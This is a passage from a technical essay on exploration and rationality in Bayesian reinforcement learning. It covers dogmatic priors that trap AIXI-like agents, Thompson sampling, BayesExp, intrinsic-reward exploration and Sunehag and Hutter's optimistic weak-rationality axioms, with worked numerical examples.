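The safe machine is worth 6, so she should pull the other one only if q is above 0.268. Planning to continue after a failure doesn't change this threshold, because a failure can only lower q.

She starts with q at 0.5, so she tries it. If it doesn't pay, Bayes' rule lowers q to 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, and she goes back to the safe machine and stays there, since nothing she sees on it will change her mind. A good machine fails on its first pull one time in five, and in those cases she gives up an average of 0.2 per round forever.

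Greater patience makes this mistake rarer but doesn't eliminate it. With γ = 0.99, the threshold for q falls to 0.036, and she leaves only after three failures in a row. The probability that she abandons a good machine is then 0.008.

Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild described it in 1974, using a model of a shop that learns about demand by trying two prices. Even if the shop experiments optimally, it may settle permanently on the less profitable price, and two shops in identical markets may settle on different prices.

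### Good enough to stop looking

These failures depend on the prior and on γ, but even the broadest priors do not prevent failure. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist, proved that if an agent's candidates include every computable environment, then in at least one of them the agent is not *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that the value of its policy does not approach the best value attainable from the history it has reached. This result holds for any positive weights on the candidates, and it applies to AIXI.

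*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof. It rescales values by a factor of 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. In the environment it uses, the agent can collect a reward of ½ at every step or enter a tunnel that pays nothing for a long time. The tunnel is longer the later the agent enters it, and entering at step t leaves it with a value of at most 1/t. The argument then runs as follows:

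1. Suppose the agent enters the tunnel infinitely often. At each entry its true value is at most 1/t, which shrinks to zero.
2. Because its predictions merge with the truth along its own path, its estimate of that value must shrink to zero at those moments too.
3. The environment is deterministic and nothing ever contradicts it, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w. The agent could always collect ½ in this environment, so it must value its best plan at w/2 or more.
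4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the agent enters the tunnel only finitely often.

A second environment could be identical to the first until the agent has stopped exploring, and from then on give a reward of 1 for the action the agent no longer takes. This environment is also computable, so it was among the agent's candidates from the start. The agent has the same history in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both, and in the second it keeps receiving ½ when it could receive 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

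### A prior that enforces any habit

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter describe a more drastic problem. They start with an ordinary mixture ξ over all computable environments and any computable policy π, however foolish. They then add an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates, an outcome they call hell. The new prior gives the original mixture only ε times the weight of the added environment, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so by the usual standard this prior is as broad as AIXI's.

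As long as the agent follows π, the two parts of this prior make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. The probability of hell after a deviation stays at 1/(1 + ε). Deviating is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε) on the rescaled values. If following π is worth more than ε, the agent follows π.

Suppose π is "always play the first machine", which pays 0.1 per round, and ε is 0.05. The agent assigns a probability of about 0.95 to the hypothesis that switching leads to hell. Even if switching gave a reward of 1 forever under all its other hypotheses, it would be worth at most 0.048. Staying is worth about 0.1, so the agent stays. It would consider switching only if it expected the first machine to pay less than about 0.05.

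Since π can be any computable policy, each computable policy has a version of AIXI that imitates it almost perfectly. This is true even in prediction tasks, where AIXI might seem safest. If π gets only every third bit right, it earns an average reward of one third, and so does an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior. Random guessing would do better. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem because a punishment that lasts forever doesn't deter it.

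The same construction undermines optimality claims that depend on the prior. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average value across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score under its own prior, but Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a different universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable prior.

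Pure prediction has no comparable problem, because changing the universal computer used to define Solomonoff's prior changes the number of errors on a computable sequence only by a constant.

### Where the Bayesian agent does succeed

A Bayesian agent does succeed in a learnable class of environments. Hutter's proof takes a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … whose value approaches the best attainable in every environment of the class, starting from the histories that the Bayesian agent itself produces. The Bayesian policy has the highest weighted average value at every history h, so its weighted average shortfall is no larger than that of π_t. If μ is the true environment, this gives

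w(μ | h) × (Bayesian agent's shortfall in μ) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) × (shortfall of π_t in ν)

The right-hand side goes to zero by assumption. Since the posterior weight of the truth does not go to zero, the Bayesian agent's shortfall must go to zero.

The best-known application is to ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. In a *Markov decision process*, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process is *ergodic* if the agent is sure to keep returning to its starting state whatever policy it follows. No mistake is permanent in such a process, and the agent can explore everything to a given accuracy in a roughly fixed number of steps, whenever it starts.

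That is enough only if the agent looks further ahead over time, so that the share of its future taken up by a round of exploration shrinks toward zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that with a constant γ, a dogmatic prior can trap a Bayesian agent even in this well-behaved class. The corridor isn't ergodic, but it shows why the horizon matters. With γ fixed at 0.9, the trip is as unattractive at step 1,000 as at step 1. If the agent kept becoming more patient, it would eventually go. Most reinforcement learning uses a constant γ, so this positive result doesn't cover the standard case.

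Sunehag and Hutter prove another positive result, their Theorem 19, for a constant γ. The prior must give the truth positive weight and be *optimistic*, meaning that from some time on, the agent expects at least as much from its best plan as the best policy would really earn. Because of merging, the true value of the agent's policy is eventually within ε of what the agent expects from it. Optimism makes that expectation at least the best attainable value, so the agent's policy is eventually within ε of the best.

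The agent in the corridor fails the second condition, because it expects 0 where the best policy earns 3.12. Sunehag and Hutter repair this by adding a third environment with a very high reward in room 6. With γ = 0.9, it's enough to give 1 per cent of the weight to an environment in which room 6 gives a reward of 24 per step, and split the rest equally between the other two. The trip then has a slightly positive expected value, so the agent goes and learns which environment it is in. If it is in the bad one, it has lost 6.13 by finding out.

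A designer can choose an optimistic prior, but the condition concerns what the agent expects later. The unlucky gambler first expected 6.52, which is more than the safe machine's 6. After one failure she expected 6, while a good machine would be worth 8. Bad luck had removed her optimism before she learned anything reliable. Sunehag and Hutter themselves call the condition restrictive.

### What a Bayesian can reply

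A Bayesian can say that the agent in the corridor is right to stay where it is. At γ = 0.9 and with equal weights, the trip has an expected loss of 1.50. A designer who put 500 agents in good corridors and 500 in bad ones would lose about 1,500 in total by sending them all to room 6. This answer is complete if the weights are the designer's real beliefs or match how often each environment occurs. It is much less convincing for AIXI, whose weights come from the lengths of programs on a computer that somebody had to choose. If nobody believes those weights, acting optimally under them does little to justify the agent's choice.

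A better reply is that an agent has to give up reward to guarantee success. To be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, it has to keep exploring forever, each time for long enough to cover almost all of the future it cares about. Otherwise it would miss an opportunity that opened up after it stopped exploring. It must also try actions that might ruin it, in case they lead to something good. And since asymptotic optimality concerns only the limit, an agent can waste its first million steps and still be asymptotically optimal.

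Non-Bayesian agents can fail in the same way. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is certain to approach the best attainable value in every computable environment. Weaker guarantees, which allow occasional lapses, are possible, but a designer can reasonably decide that even those require too great a sacrifice. The argument for the Bayesian design is then that ignoring certain possibilities is a good bet, and we can judge that bet only if we have some reason to trust the prior.

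The Bayesian might also blame the prior and propose choosing a sensible one, since nobody would deliberately give a 95 per cent probability to eternal punishment for switching slot machines. This solves the problem of the dogmatic prior in any small problem that a designer understands. It is harder to apply to AIXI, because researchers have not found a natural universal computer to define its prior.

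One suggestion is to require that the chosen computer and some reference computer can each imitate the other with a short program. With ε = 0.05, the computer behind a dogmatic prior needs only 5 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The number of extra bits the ordinary computer needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends mainly on how complicated π is, and a policy like "always press the left button" is simple. Many bad priors would therefore pass the test.

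Blaming the prior also fails to answer Orseau, whose proof works for every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments.

### Acting on a random hypothesis

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses the same prior and posterior as the Bayesian agent but chooses actions differently. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. As Leike, Lattimore and colleagues put it in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, a Bayesian agent averages over environments and then picks a policy, while Thompson sampling averages over the best policies for each environment.

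In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the agent draws the good environment half the time and walks to room 6. After ten draws, the chance that it has never gone there is about one in a thousand. If the environment turns out to be bad, the agent may have to stay in room 6 until its next draw, because it acts on each draw for a fixed number of steps. At γ = 0.9, 44 steps cover 99 per cent of the discounted future.

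Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal *in mean* for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The expected gap between its value and the best attainable value goes to zero, whatever the discounting. It can still make bad mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become rarer. The idea behind the result is that, at any time, the environments the agent might draw are of three kinds:

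- Some have a best policy that is also nearly best in the true environment, so drawing one does no harm.
- Some promise more than the truth can deliver. Acting on one leads to disappointing rewards, and the agent lowers its weight.
- Some promise too little, and acting on one may teach the agent nothing. But when it draws an environment of the first kind, its rewards are better than these gloomy ones predicted, so they lose weight too.

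The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing from the first group often enough for this to work. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, its total lost reward grows more slowly than the number of steps. With a constant γ, this result requires recovery to become faster over time, which is a strong assumption.

Thompson sampling can have a much lower expected reward under the prior than the Bayesian policy. In an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the first slot machine pays slightly less than 1, exactly one of n others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose n is 100 and the first machine pays 0.99. An impatient Bayesian keeps playing the first machine and loses 0.01 per round compared with the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, and loses roughly 50 in total. The Bayesian would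 take about 5,000 rounds to lose that much.

Thompson sampling can also miss information that is easy to get. Leike and colleagues report a finding by Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári that the most efficient way to explore sometimes involves an action the agent already knows to be inferior. For example, suppose one of 100 machines always pays and the others never do, and pressing a button earns nothing but reveals which one pays. An agent that knew its environment would go straight to the right machine, so no environment's best policy includes pressing the button. Thompson sampling therefore never presses it and loses about 50 rounds on average, even if it draws a new environment from its beliefs after every pull, while a sufficiently patient Bayesian agent presses the button and loses only one round.

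Thompson sampling breaks the strict axioms. Between draws, it behaves like an agent that is certain of one environment, which is consistent. But in room 1 it can be certain of the bad environment at one draw and of the good one at the next, although it has learned nothing in between. Conditioning a single prior cannot produce that change. Judged by the mixture, the agent loses an expected 1.50 each time it sets out. It gains its guarantee by sometimes taking actions that are suboptimal under its own posterior.

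### Exploring for information

Another option is to add exploration to the Bayesian agent. Lattimore's *BayesExp* calculates how much information it could expect to gain about which environment is true. If this is above a threshold, it follows the most informative policy for a while. Otherwise it takes the Bayesian action for one step. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent eventually investigates anything it could learn about. A round trip in the corridor provides one bit of information because it takes the agent from even odds to certainty. Once the threshold is below one bit and the agent looks at least five steps ahead, BayesExp goes to room 6, and afterwards it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

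Lattimore proved that BayesExp is *weakly* asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall over time goes to zero, as long as its horizon doesn't grow too fast. The guarantee again covers every environment in the class. But BayesExp explores without regard to reward. With γ = 0.5, the trip to room 6 is worth −1.75 in the good environment and about −2 in the bad one, so BayesExp would eventually make the trip even though no prior over the two environments could justify it.

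That is why Sunehag and Hutter consider BayesExp irrational even by their looser axioms, which require an agent to reject a sure loss. Thompson sampling would stay in room 1 at γ = 0.5, because staying is the best policy in both environments.

Practical systems seldom calculate information gain over a list of environments. They often add an *intrinsic reward* instead, such as a bonus for seeing something rare or hard to predict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines whether policies that maximise these bonuses collect the best evidence available. It compares policies by what their histories reveal about paths the agent did not take. One policy explores at least as well as another if someone who had only the first policy's history could reproduce, to any desired accuracy, the observations the second would have produced, whichever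 environment is true.

In the corridor, a trip to room 6 explores strictly better than staying in room 1. An agent that stays records only zeros, so anyone can reproduce its record. But someone with only that record would have to guess the reward in room 6.

The paper's own example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but leaves the display off afterwards. Playing doesn't reveal this, but keeps the display running with random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it learns nothing from watching it. It notices the alarm if it rings in either mode, but if it chose to play, it can't establish from any finite period of silence that the alarm will never ring.

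Viteri and colleagues prove that several standard bonuses favour play:

- A bonus for rarely seen observations does so whenever the agent is scored over 64 steps or more, because the display keeps producing varied labels.
- Two rewards for observations that are hard to predict do so for every discount factor between 0 and 1, because the agent never runs out of coin tosses to fail to predict.
- Empowerment, which rewards an agent for having influence over its future observations, does so because the buttons change the digits on the display.

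These results concern policies that maximise each reward exactly, so they don't show how often a trained system would make the same mistake. Some rewards do pass the test. If the list of environments is finite and each has positive prior weight, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher undiscounted total of expected information gain. This supports BayesExp's choice of what to measure, but not its choice of when to explore. The comparison leaves out the reward the agent is supposed to earn, so the trip to room 6 counts as an improvement even at γ = 0.5, when nothing the agent could find there would make the trip worthwhile.

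## Weakening the axioms to allow optimism

Thompson sampling and BayesExp make an agent explore, but both violate the strict axioms. Sunehag and Hutter prefer to weaken the axioms. They drop the symmetry between accepting and rejecting a bet, which lets an agent hold a set of priors and act on the most optimistic one.

### Why accepting and rejecting can differ

Under the strict axioms, an agent accepts a bet x exactly when it rejects −x, the same bet taken from the other side. The usual defence of this rule is that a bookmaker could otherwise profit from an agent by selling it both sides at slightly bad prices. Sunehag and Hutter answer that a reinforcement learner makes one choice at a time, so it never accepts several bets together. They claim only that such an agent is "not necessarily vulnerable" to a sure loss.

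Their other reason is partial feedback. If an agent sees the outcome of a bet only when it accepts, then accepting gives it information as well as a payoff, and it may be able to use that information to earn more later.

A strictly rational agent can take this into account if it plans far enough ahead, because the value of a whole policy includes what the agent will learn. The argument therefore applies mainly to agents that can't plan that far, such as the earlier gambler who plays 1,000 rounds but plans only two at a time, and so never tries the uncertain machine.

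Suppose she replaces her single prior of 0.4 with a set of priors from 0.2 to 0.6 and acts on the most optimistic one. Over two rounds, trying the uncertain machine is then worth 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.6 = 1.44, against 1.2 for playing safe, so she tries it at once and learns the truth. She would have done the same with her original prior if she had planned for all 1,000 rounds. Her optimism makes up for the later benefits that her short plan leaves out, but only if the highest prior in her set is above about 0.43, and she can't work out from the two-round calculation how high to set it.

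### Four weaker axioms

Sunehag and Hutter call an agent weakly rational, or a rational optimist, if it satisfies four axioms:

1. Disjoint completeness: it either accepts or rejects every bet, and never does both.
2. Optimism: if it rejects x, it accepts −x.
3. Convexity of rejecting: if it rejects x and y, it rejects λx + γy for all positive numbers λ and γ.
4. Rejecting sure losses: if every payoff in x is negative, it rejects x.

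The second axiom keeps half of the old symmetry, so the agent can't reject both sides of a bet but can accept both. It still accepts every sure profit, because it rejects the other side, which is a sure loss.

They prove that such an agent has a set P of priors. It accepts every bet that has a positive expected payoff under at least one prior in P, and it rejects every bet that has a negative expected payoff under all of them. The proof resembles the one for a single prior, and runs as follows with some details filled in:

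1. By convexity, the rejected bets form a convex cone. The cone cannot fill the whole space, because the agent never rejects both x and −x.
2. Flat surfaces through the origin enclose any such cone. For each surface that has the whole cone on one side, let p be the vector at right angles to it, pointing away from the cone. Every rejected bet then has Σ p_i x_i ≤ 0 for every p. Conversely, a bet for which the sum is negative for every p lies inside the cone, so the agent rejects it.
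3. None of the p_i can be negative. If p₁ were, a bet with a huge loss on outcome 1 and tiny losses elsewhere would have a positive sum, although the agent rejects it as a sure loss. Dividing each p by the sum of its entries turns it into a probability distribution.
4. If Σ p_i x_i is positive for some p, the agent does not reject x, so by the first axiom it accepts x.

Under the strict axioms, the rejected bets fill half the space, so there is only one possible surface and one prior. The weak axioms allow the rejected bets to form a narrower cone, which gives a larger set of priors. The eager cook from earlier accepts (1, −k) up to k = 12 and (−1, k) from k = 5, so her priors for a good egg range from 5/6 to 12/13.

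Sunehag and Hutter also say that a set with as many priors as outcomes is always enough. This is true for two outcomes, where the set is an interval and its two ends determine every decision, but not in general for three. With three outcomes the set could be a disc, and no three priors would lead to the same decisions as a disc.

### Choosing between options

As before, the agent regards option x as at least as good as option y if it would accept the bet x − y. To choose among several options, Sunehag and Hutter have it pick the one with the highest value of

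max over p in P of Σ p_i x_i

Under this optimistic rule, an agent judges each option by the prior that favours it most. In their example, one option returns between 0.2 and 0.85, and another returns between 0.7 and 0.8. An optimistic agent can take the first, because 0.85 is more than 0.8. A strictly rational agent with a uniform belief over each interval must take the second, because it expects 0.75 from that option and 0.525 from the first.

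A patient Bayesian with the same uniform belief might still try the first option. Suppose its return is the same every round, and treat the second option as a sure 0.75. Trying the first option lowers the expected return in the opening round by 0.225. There is a 2 in 13 chance that its return is above 0.75, in which case the agent gains an average of 0.05 in each later round. The trial is worthwhile if there are at least 31 rounds. An optimist tries the first option even if there is only one round, when it can learn nothing useful.

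### Two bets that lose for certain

Giving up symmetry has a drawback. Suppose an agent's priors for an event A range from 0.3 to 0.7, and a bookmaker offers it two bets, each written as the payoff if A happens and the payoff if it does not.

| Bet | Expected payoff if P(A) = 0.3 | Expected payoff if P(A) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1.5) | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| (−1.2, 1.3) | +0.55 | −0.45 |
| Both together: (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.20 | −0.20 |

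Each bet is favourable under some prior, so if the agent judges the bets separately, it accepts both and loses 0.2 whatever happens. It would reject them as a package.

This violates transitivity. The agent considers holding both bets at least as good as holding only the first, and holding only the first at least as good as holding nothing, but it prefers holding nothing to holding both. The strict axioms prevent this by requiring an agent to accept the sum of any two bets it accepts. The weak axioms drop that rule.

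Economists have studied the same kind of preference. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes the "justifiable preferences" that Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper proposed in 2011. Someone with such preferences considers x at least as good as y if at least one prior in their set supports that judgement. These preferences are complete but can violate transitivity. Truman Bewley's opposite rule, which requires every prior in the set to agree, guarantees transitivity but leaves some options unranked.

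Nakamura and Yanagita also study a weaker form of transitivity. It requires only that if an agent ranks one sure amount at least as high as an uncertain bet, and that bet at least as high as a second sure amount, then the first amount is not smaller than the second. The agent in the table violates even this, because it ranks a sure −0.2 at least as high as (1, −1.5), and (1, −1.5) at least as high as zero.

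Intransitive preferences are a serious defect by most standards. According to *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013), transitivity is enough to rule out money pumps, which are cycles of choices that let someone exploit a decision maker. Bowling and colleagues include transitivity among their requirements for a goal on the grounds that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences.

The agent can avoid this trap by applying the optimistic rule to its combined holdings. After it accepts (1, −1.5), its holdings are worth 0.25 under the most favorable prior. Adding the second bet would reduce that to −0.2, so it declines. The rule gives every set of holdings a single number, so the agent's preferences at any one time cannot form a cycle.

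But the agent then violates independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It prefers (−1.2, 1.3) to nothing, valuing them at 0.55 and 0. Adding (1, −1.5) to both options gives (−0.2, −0.2) and (1, −1.5), and the agent now prefers the second. Sunehag and Hutter's definition of preference satisfies independence but not transitivity, while their rule for choosing satisfies transitivity but not independence.

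### Whether learning between bets helps

If the agent takes the two bets one after the other, judges each on its own and learns nothing in between, it still loses 0.2 for certain. If it finds out after the first bet whether A happened, it will refuse the second bet if it knows that bet will lose. It ends with 1 if A happened, so the loss is no longer certain.

A bookmaker could also offer the bets on separate draws with the same unknown chance of A, using (1, −1.5) on odd draws and (−1.2, 1.3) on even ones. No pair is a sure loss, because the agent wins 2.3 if A happens on the first draw but not the second. But its expected loss is 0.2 per pair whatever the chance of A.

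The agent sees the result of each draw, so it can narrow its set of priors. It accepts (1, −1.5) only if the set reaches up to 0.6, and (−1.2, 1.3) only if it reaches down to 0.52. If the set is an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, it becomes too narrow to reach both values after at most about 600 draws, by which time the expected loss is about 60.

Learning can also create a sure loss, even for an agent that takes all its holdings into account. Suppose half of all eggs are good and half of all eggs are marked. The agent has two priors. Under one, 70 per cent of marked eggs and 30 per cent of unmarked eggs are good. Under the other, the figures are reversed. The agent owns a ticket that pays 1 if a particular egg is good.

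The ticket is worth 0.5 under both priors, so the agent sells it for 0.52. Then it checks whether the egg has the mark. The ticket is now worth 0.7 under the first prior if the mark is there, and under the second if it isn't. The agent uses the more optimistic prior, so either way it values the ticket at 0.7 and buys it back for 0.65. It now has the ticket it started with and has lost 0.13.

This agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule and applies the optimistic rule at every step. It loses because it changes which prior it acts on. If it had kept acting on the first prior, it would have bought the ticket back only if the egg had a mark.

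Again, the loss is temporary if the agent gets enough feedback. Suppose it sees whether each egg was good, and discards a prior once the results are at least 100 times as probable under the other. It needs about 15 eggs on average to discard one, and loses about 2 in total. So taking bets in sequence doesn't protect an optimist from exploitation, although learning limits how long the exploitation can last.

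### The optimistic agent

Researchers had already used optimism to make agents explore in Markov decision processes. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, extend the idea to environments that can depend on the whole history. Their simplest agent starts with a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one, and works like this:

1. It finds the environment on the list that offers the highest attainable value, along with the policy that attains it.
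2. It follows that policy.
3. After each observation, it removes every environment that predicted something else.
4. If it has removed the environment it was acting on, it goes back to step 1.

They prove that from some time on, this agent does exactly as well as the best policy could from the history it has reached. The list is finite, so at some point the agent removes an environment for the last time. After that, the predictions of its chosen environment are always correct, and the agent receives exactly the rewards it predicted. The true environment is still on the list, so the predicted value is at least as high as the best attainable value. The agent can't do better than that, so it must attain the best value.

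The proof doesn't require the agent to identify the true environment. A gambler who expects every machine to pay 1, and finds that the first one does, can play it forever without learning that the others never pay. The proof needs a constant discount factor, because otherwise the agent might abandon a plan that was going as expected.

### Counting the mistakes

Sunehag and Hutter also limit the number of steps at which the agent's policy is worth more than ε less than the best one. Suppose that the agent's chosen environment will predict correctly for the next ℓ steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after those steps is worth at most γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) now. Setting this equal to ε gives

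ℓ = log(ε(1 − γ)) / log γ

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, ℓ is about 44, so the agent can be more than 0.1 below the best value only in the 44 steps before an observation contradicts its chosen environment. The paper's simplified formula, −log(ε(1 − γ))/(1 − γ), gives about 46 steps for each contradiction. Each contradiction removes at least one environment and never the true one, so 1,024 environments allow at most 1,023 contradictions and about 47,000 steps on which the agent falls short by more than 0.1.

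That number grows in proportion to the length of the list, which can be enormous. To improve on this, they build environments out of *laws*. A law predicts only some features of the next observation. A set of laws that never conflict and together predict every feature defines an environment.

Their example is an environment that always shows the same list of binary features. With ten features, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such environments but only 20 laws, two for each feature. The true environment obeys ten of the laws, so observations can contradict only the other ten. This reduces the limit from about 47,000 steps to about 460.

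The example is almost too easy, because the agent sees all ten features at once and can identify its environment from a single observation. Ten slot machines, each of which either always pays 1 or never pays, are a better test because the gambler sees only the result of the machine she plays. There are again 1,024 environments and 20 laws, such as "machine 3 pays 1". If only the last machine she tries pays, she wastes nine pulls.

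She would waste nine pulls whether or not anyone had described the problem in terms of laws, but laws give a better count of her mistakes. The original limit is so high because it counts a separate contradiction for each environment, when one failed pull rules out half of those that remain.

An agent can also start with a few environments as hypotheses and add more over time. Sunehag and Hutter count the steps at which the agent's hypotheses gave different values for its plan. The agent can add an environment only when that count is below a threshold that grows over time, and they also limit how fast the list can grow. For deterministic environments, the share of steps on which the agent makes a mistake then falls to zero, even if the full list is infinite. The formal proof covers agents that consider only the next reward, and Sunehag and Hutter explain how to extend it. Adding environments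 more slowly leads to fewer mistakes in the long run, but the agent may take longer to add the true one.

### Chance, and several mixtures at once

If environments involve chance, an observation may make an environment unlikely without ruling it out. The agent then removes an environment once the history's probability under that environment falls to a fraction z of its highest probability under any environment. Sunehag and Hutter prove that with a list of m environments, the agent approaches the best attainable value with probability at least 1 − z(m − 1).

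With γ = 0.9, the unlucky gambler gives up on a possible dud after one failure. A good machine fails on 20 per cent of pulls, so she abandons a good machine one time in five. An optimist with z = 0.001 gives up only after five failures in a row, because 0.2⁵ (0.00032) is below z and 0.2⁴ (0.0016) is not. She abandons a good machine about three times in 10,000.

Their Theorem 21 covers an agent that keeps a finite set of mixtures and never removes any. Each mixture must give every history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. A mixture meets this condition if it gives the true environment a positive weight. From some time on, the expected value of the best plan under at least one mixture in the set must also be at least as high as the value the best policy would achieve in the true environment. Under these conditions, the agent's value approaches the best attainable value.

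A single mixture would have to stay optimistic throughout, but here different mixtures can be optimistic at different times. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, for example, the agent sets out for room 6 if any of its mixtures gives the good environment a weight of more than 0.66.

The proof again relies on merging. The mixtures' estimates of what the agent's policy will earn eventually agree, so the highest estimate comes close to the true value. The agent may act on a different mixture at each step, so Sunehag and Hutter construct an environment that always behaves like the mixture the agent is currently using. They show that the agent's policy is worth at least as much in this combined environment as any single mixture predicts.

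They suggest using the theorem to make AIXI depend less on the choice of universal computer. A designer could pick several natural candidates, such as machines based on the programming languages C and Haskell, and give the agent one mixture for each. They say this only alleviates the problem. No finite set of such mixtures can satisfy the theorem's conditions in every computable environment. Each mixture gives every computable environment a positive weight, so the first condition always holds. But Lattimore and Hutter showed that no agent approaches the best attainable value in every computable environment, so the optimism condition must fail in at least one.

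### When the hope is false

The limits above count mistakes but don't measure the reward lost to each one. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can either earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is or open one of 1,000 doors. Its list has one environment for each door, in which opening that door always earns 1 and opening any other door earns nothing. The list also includes the true environment, in which no door earns anything.

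A reward of 1 forever is worth 100 and staying is worth 90, so the optimist opens a door. It finds nothing and keeps trying doors until it has opened all 1,000, which takes 1,000 steps without a reward. Its value at the start is 90 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004. A Bayesian who gives the true environment half the weight and divides the rest equally among the doors stays put and gets a value of 90.

To be sure of eventually doing as well as possible in all these environments, an agent has to open every door, but it doesn't have to open them all at once. If it opened one door every 100 steps, it would still find any door that gives a reward, and its value in the true environment would be about 89.5. Under the optimistic rule, the agent can't wait, because at every step there is some environment in which opening a door has a higher value than staying.

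The gambler with the possible dud has a milder version of this problem. If the machine is a dud, her five failed pulls reduce her value from 6 to about 3.5. If the machine is good, she gets almost 8. With even odds, she averages about 5.8, which is worse than never trying the machine. The Bayesian who gives up after one failure averages 6.52.

Optimism would beat that Bayesian's policy only if more than about 84 per cent of such machines were good. So a full-horizon Bayesian can do better than the optimist, judged by its own prior, and by construction it never does worse. But the optimist almost certainly won't abandon a good machine. A designer who trusts the prior has no reason to give up expected reward for that protection. Doing so may be worthwhile if the prior was chosen arbitrarily, although the designer also has to choose the list of environments the optimist uses.

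Sunehag and Hutter reply that they offer the weak axioms for agents that can't plan their entire lives. This is a good defence of the gambler who plans two rounds at a time, but it less clearly covers the agents in their theorems, which search all possible policies for the highest discounted value. We can apply the theorems to a short horizon by choosing a low γ, but the guarantee then covers only that horizon. Optimism also can't replace planning altogether. An agent that plans four steps ahead in the corridor never sets out, however optimistic it is, because room 6 is five steps away.

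### Allowing optimism without requiring it

The weak axioms permit optimism but do not require it. An agent with a single prior satisfies them, as long as it accepts bets on which it expects to break even. An agent whose set contains every possible prior also satisfies them. That agent would accept a bet that wins 0.01 on one outcome and loses a million on all the others, because some prior in its set assigns the winning outcome probability 1.

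Even an agent with a moderately wide set of priors doesn't have to act on its most hopeful one. If an option is best under at least one prior in the set, the agent considers it at least as good as each alternative. It can therefore take either the option with a return between 0.7 and 0.8 or the one with a return between 0.2 and 0.85. Reversing the roles of accepting and rejecting gives equally consistent axioms for a pessimist, who accepts a bet only if every prior favours it.

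Sunehag and Hutter answer that the axioms serve to exclude agents that do things they clearly should not, before anyone considers performance guarantees. Those guarantees then favour optimism. This is a reasonable way to design an agent, but these axioms constrain the agent much less than Savage's do. They only rule out options that no prior in the set supports, so a designer needs other arguments to decide how large the set should be and how to choose within it.

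### Random exploration

Weakening the axioms does little to answer the objection, made in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that they exclude ε-greedy exploration. Suppose an agent can choose between an option that returns at most 0.3 and one that returns at least 0.7, and it picks at random on 10 per cent of steps. On average, it takes the worse option on 5 per cent of steps and loses at least 0.02 per step. No belief about the two returns could justify this, and the loss continues as long as the agent explores this way.

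The same paper proposes a different definition, under which an action is perfectly rational if it maximises the true value in the environment where the agent is deployed. Any other action counts as a loss equal to its shortfall from that maximum. Researchers can then grade every algorithm instead of excluding some, but a random move still counts as a loss unless it happens to be the best one. The definition also penalises sensible experiments. A gambler who tries a machine that turns out to be a dud loses 0.6 by this measure, however good her reasons were. The paper deliberately evaluates results instead of beliefs, so it measures something different from what the axioms require.

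Sunehag and Hutter also object to some more deliberate forms of exploration, in which an algorithm may investigate an option whose best case is worse than another option's worst case. One such algorithm is MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), from a 2013 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag. It explores where the environments it hasn't ruled out differ most in predicted value. An optimistic agent investigates only whether an option is as good as it might be, and doesn't try to learn exactly how bad a bad option is.

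They propose keeping MERL's rule for removing environments but choosing actions optimistically. They show that the resulting agent has a comparable limit on its mistakes if it cares only about the next reward, and conjecture that the same is true for other discount factors.

The best argument for random exploration is practical, since an ε-greedy agent needs only an estimate of how good each action is. The guarantees for optimistic agents require either a list of environments that includes the true one or mixtures that give every history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, and a designer working on a complex problem may have neither.

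## Sets of priors and worst-case choice when no hypothesis is true

The guarantees so far apply mostly to *realizable* learning problems, in which the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent smaller than its world can rarely assume this. Some researchers therefore let each hypothesis describe only part of the world, by making it a set of probability distributions. The agent then judges each option by its worst expected result across the set.

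### Worlds that do not fit in the agent

An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so it needs more computing power than any of them. If the world contains the agent, or another agent just as complex, none of its hypotheses can describe that world exactly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a framework called *infra-Bayesianism* with Alex Appel, gave a second reason why an agent can't have a perfect model of itself. If someone told the agent what it was about to do, it could do the opposite.

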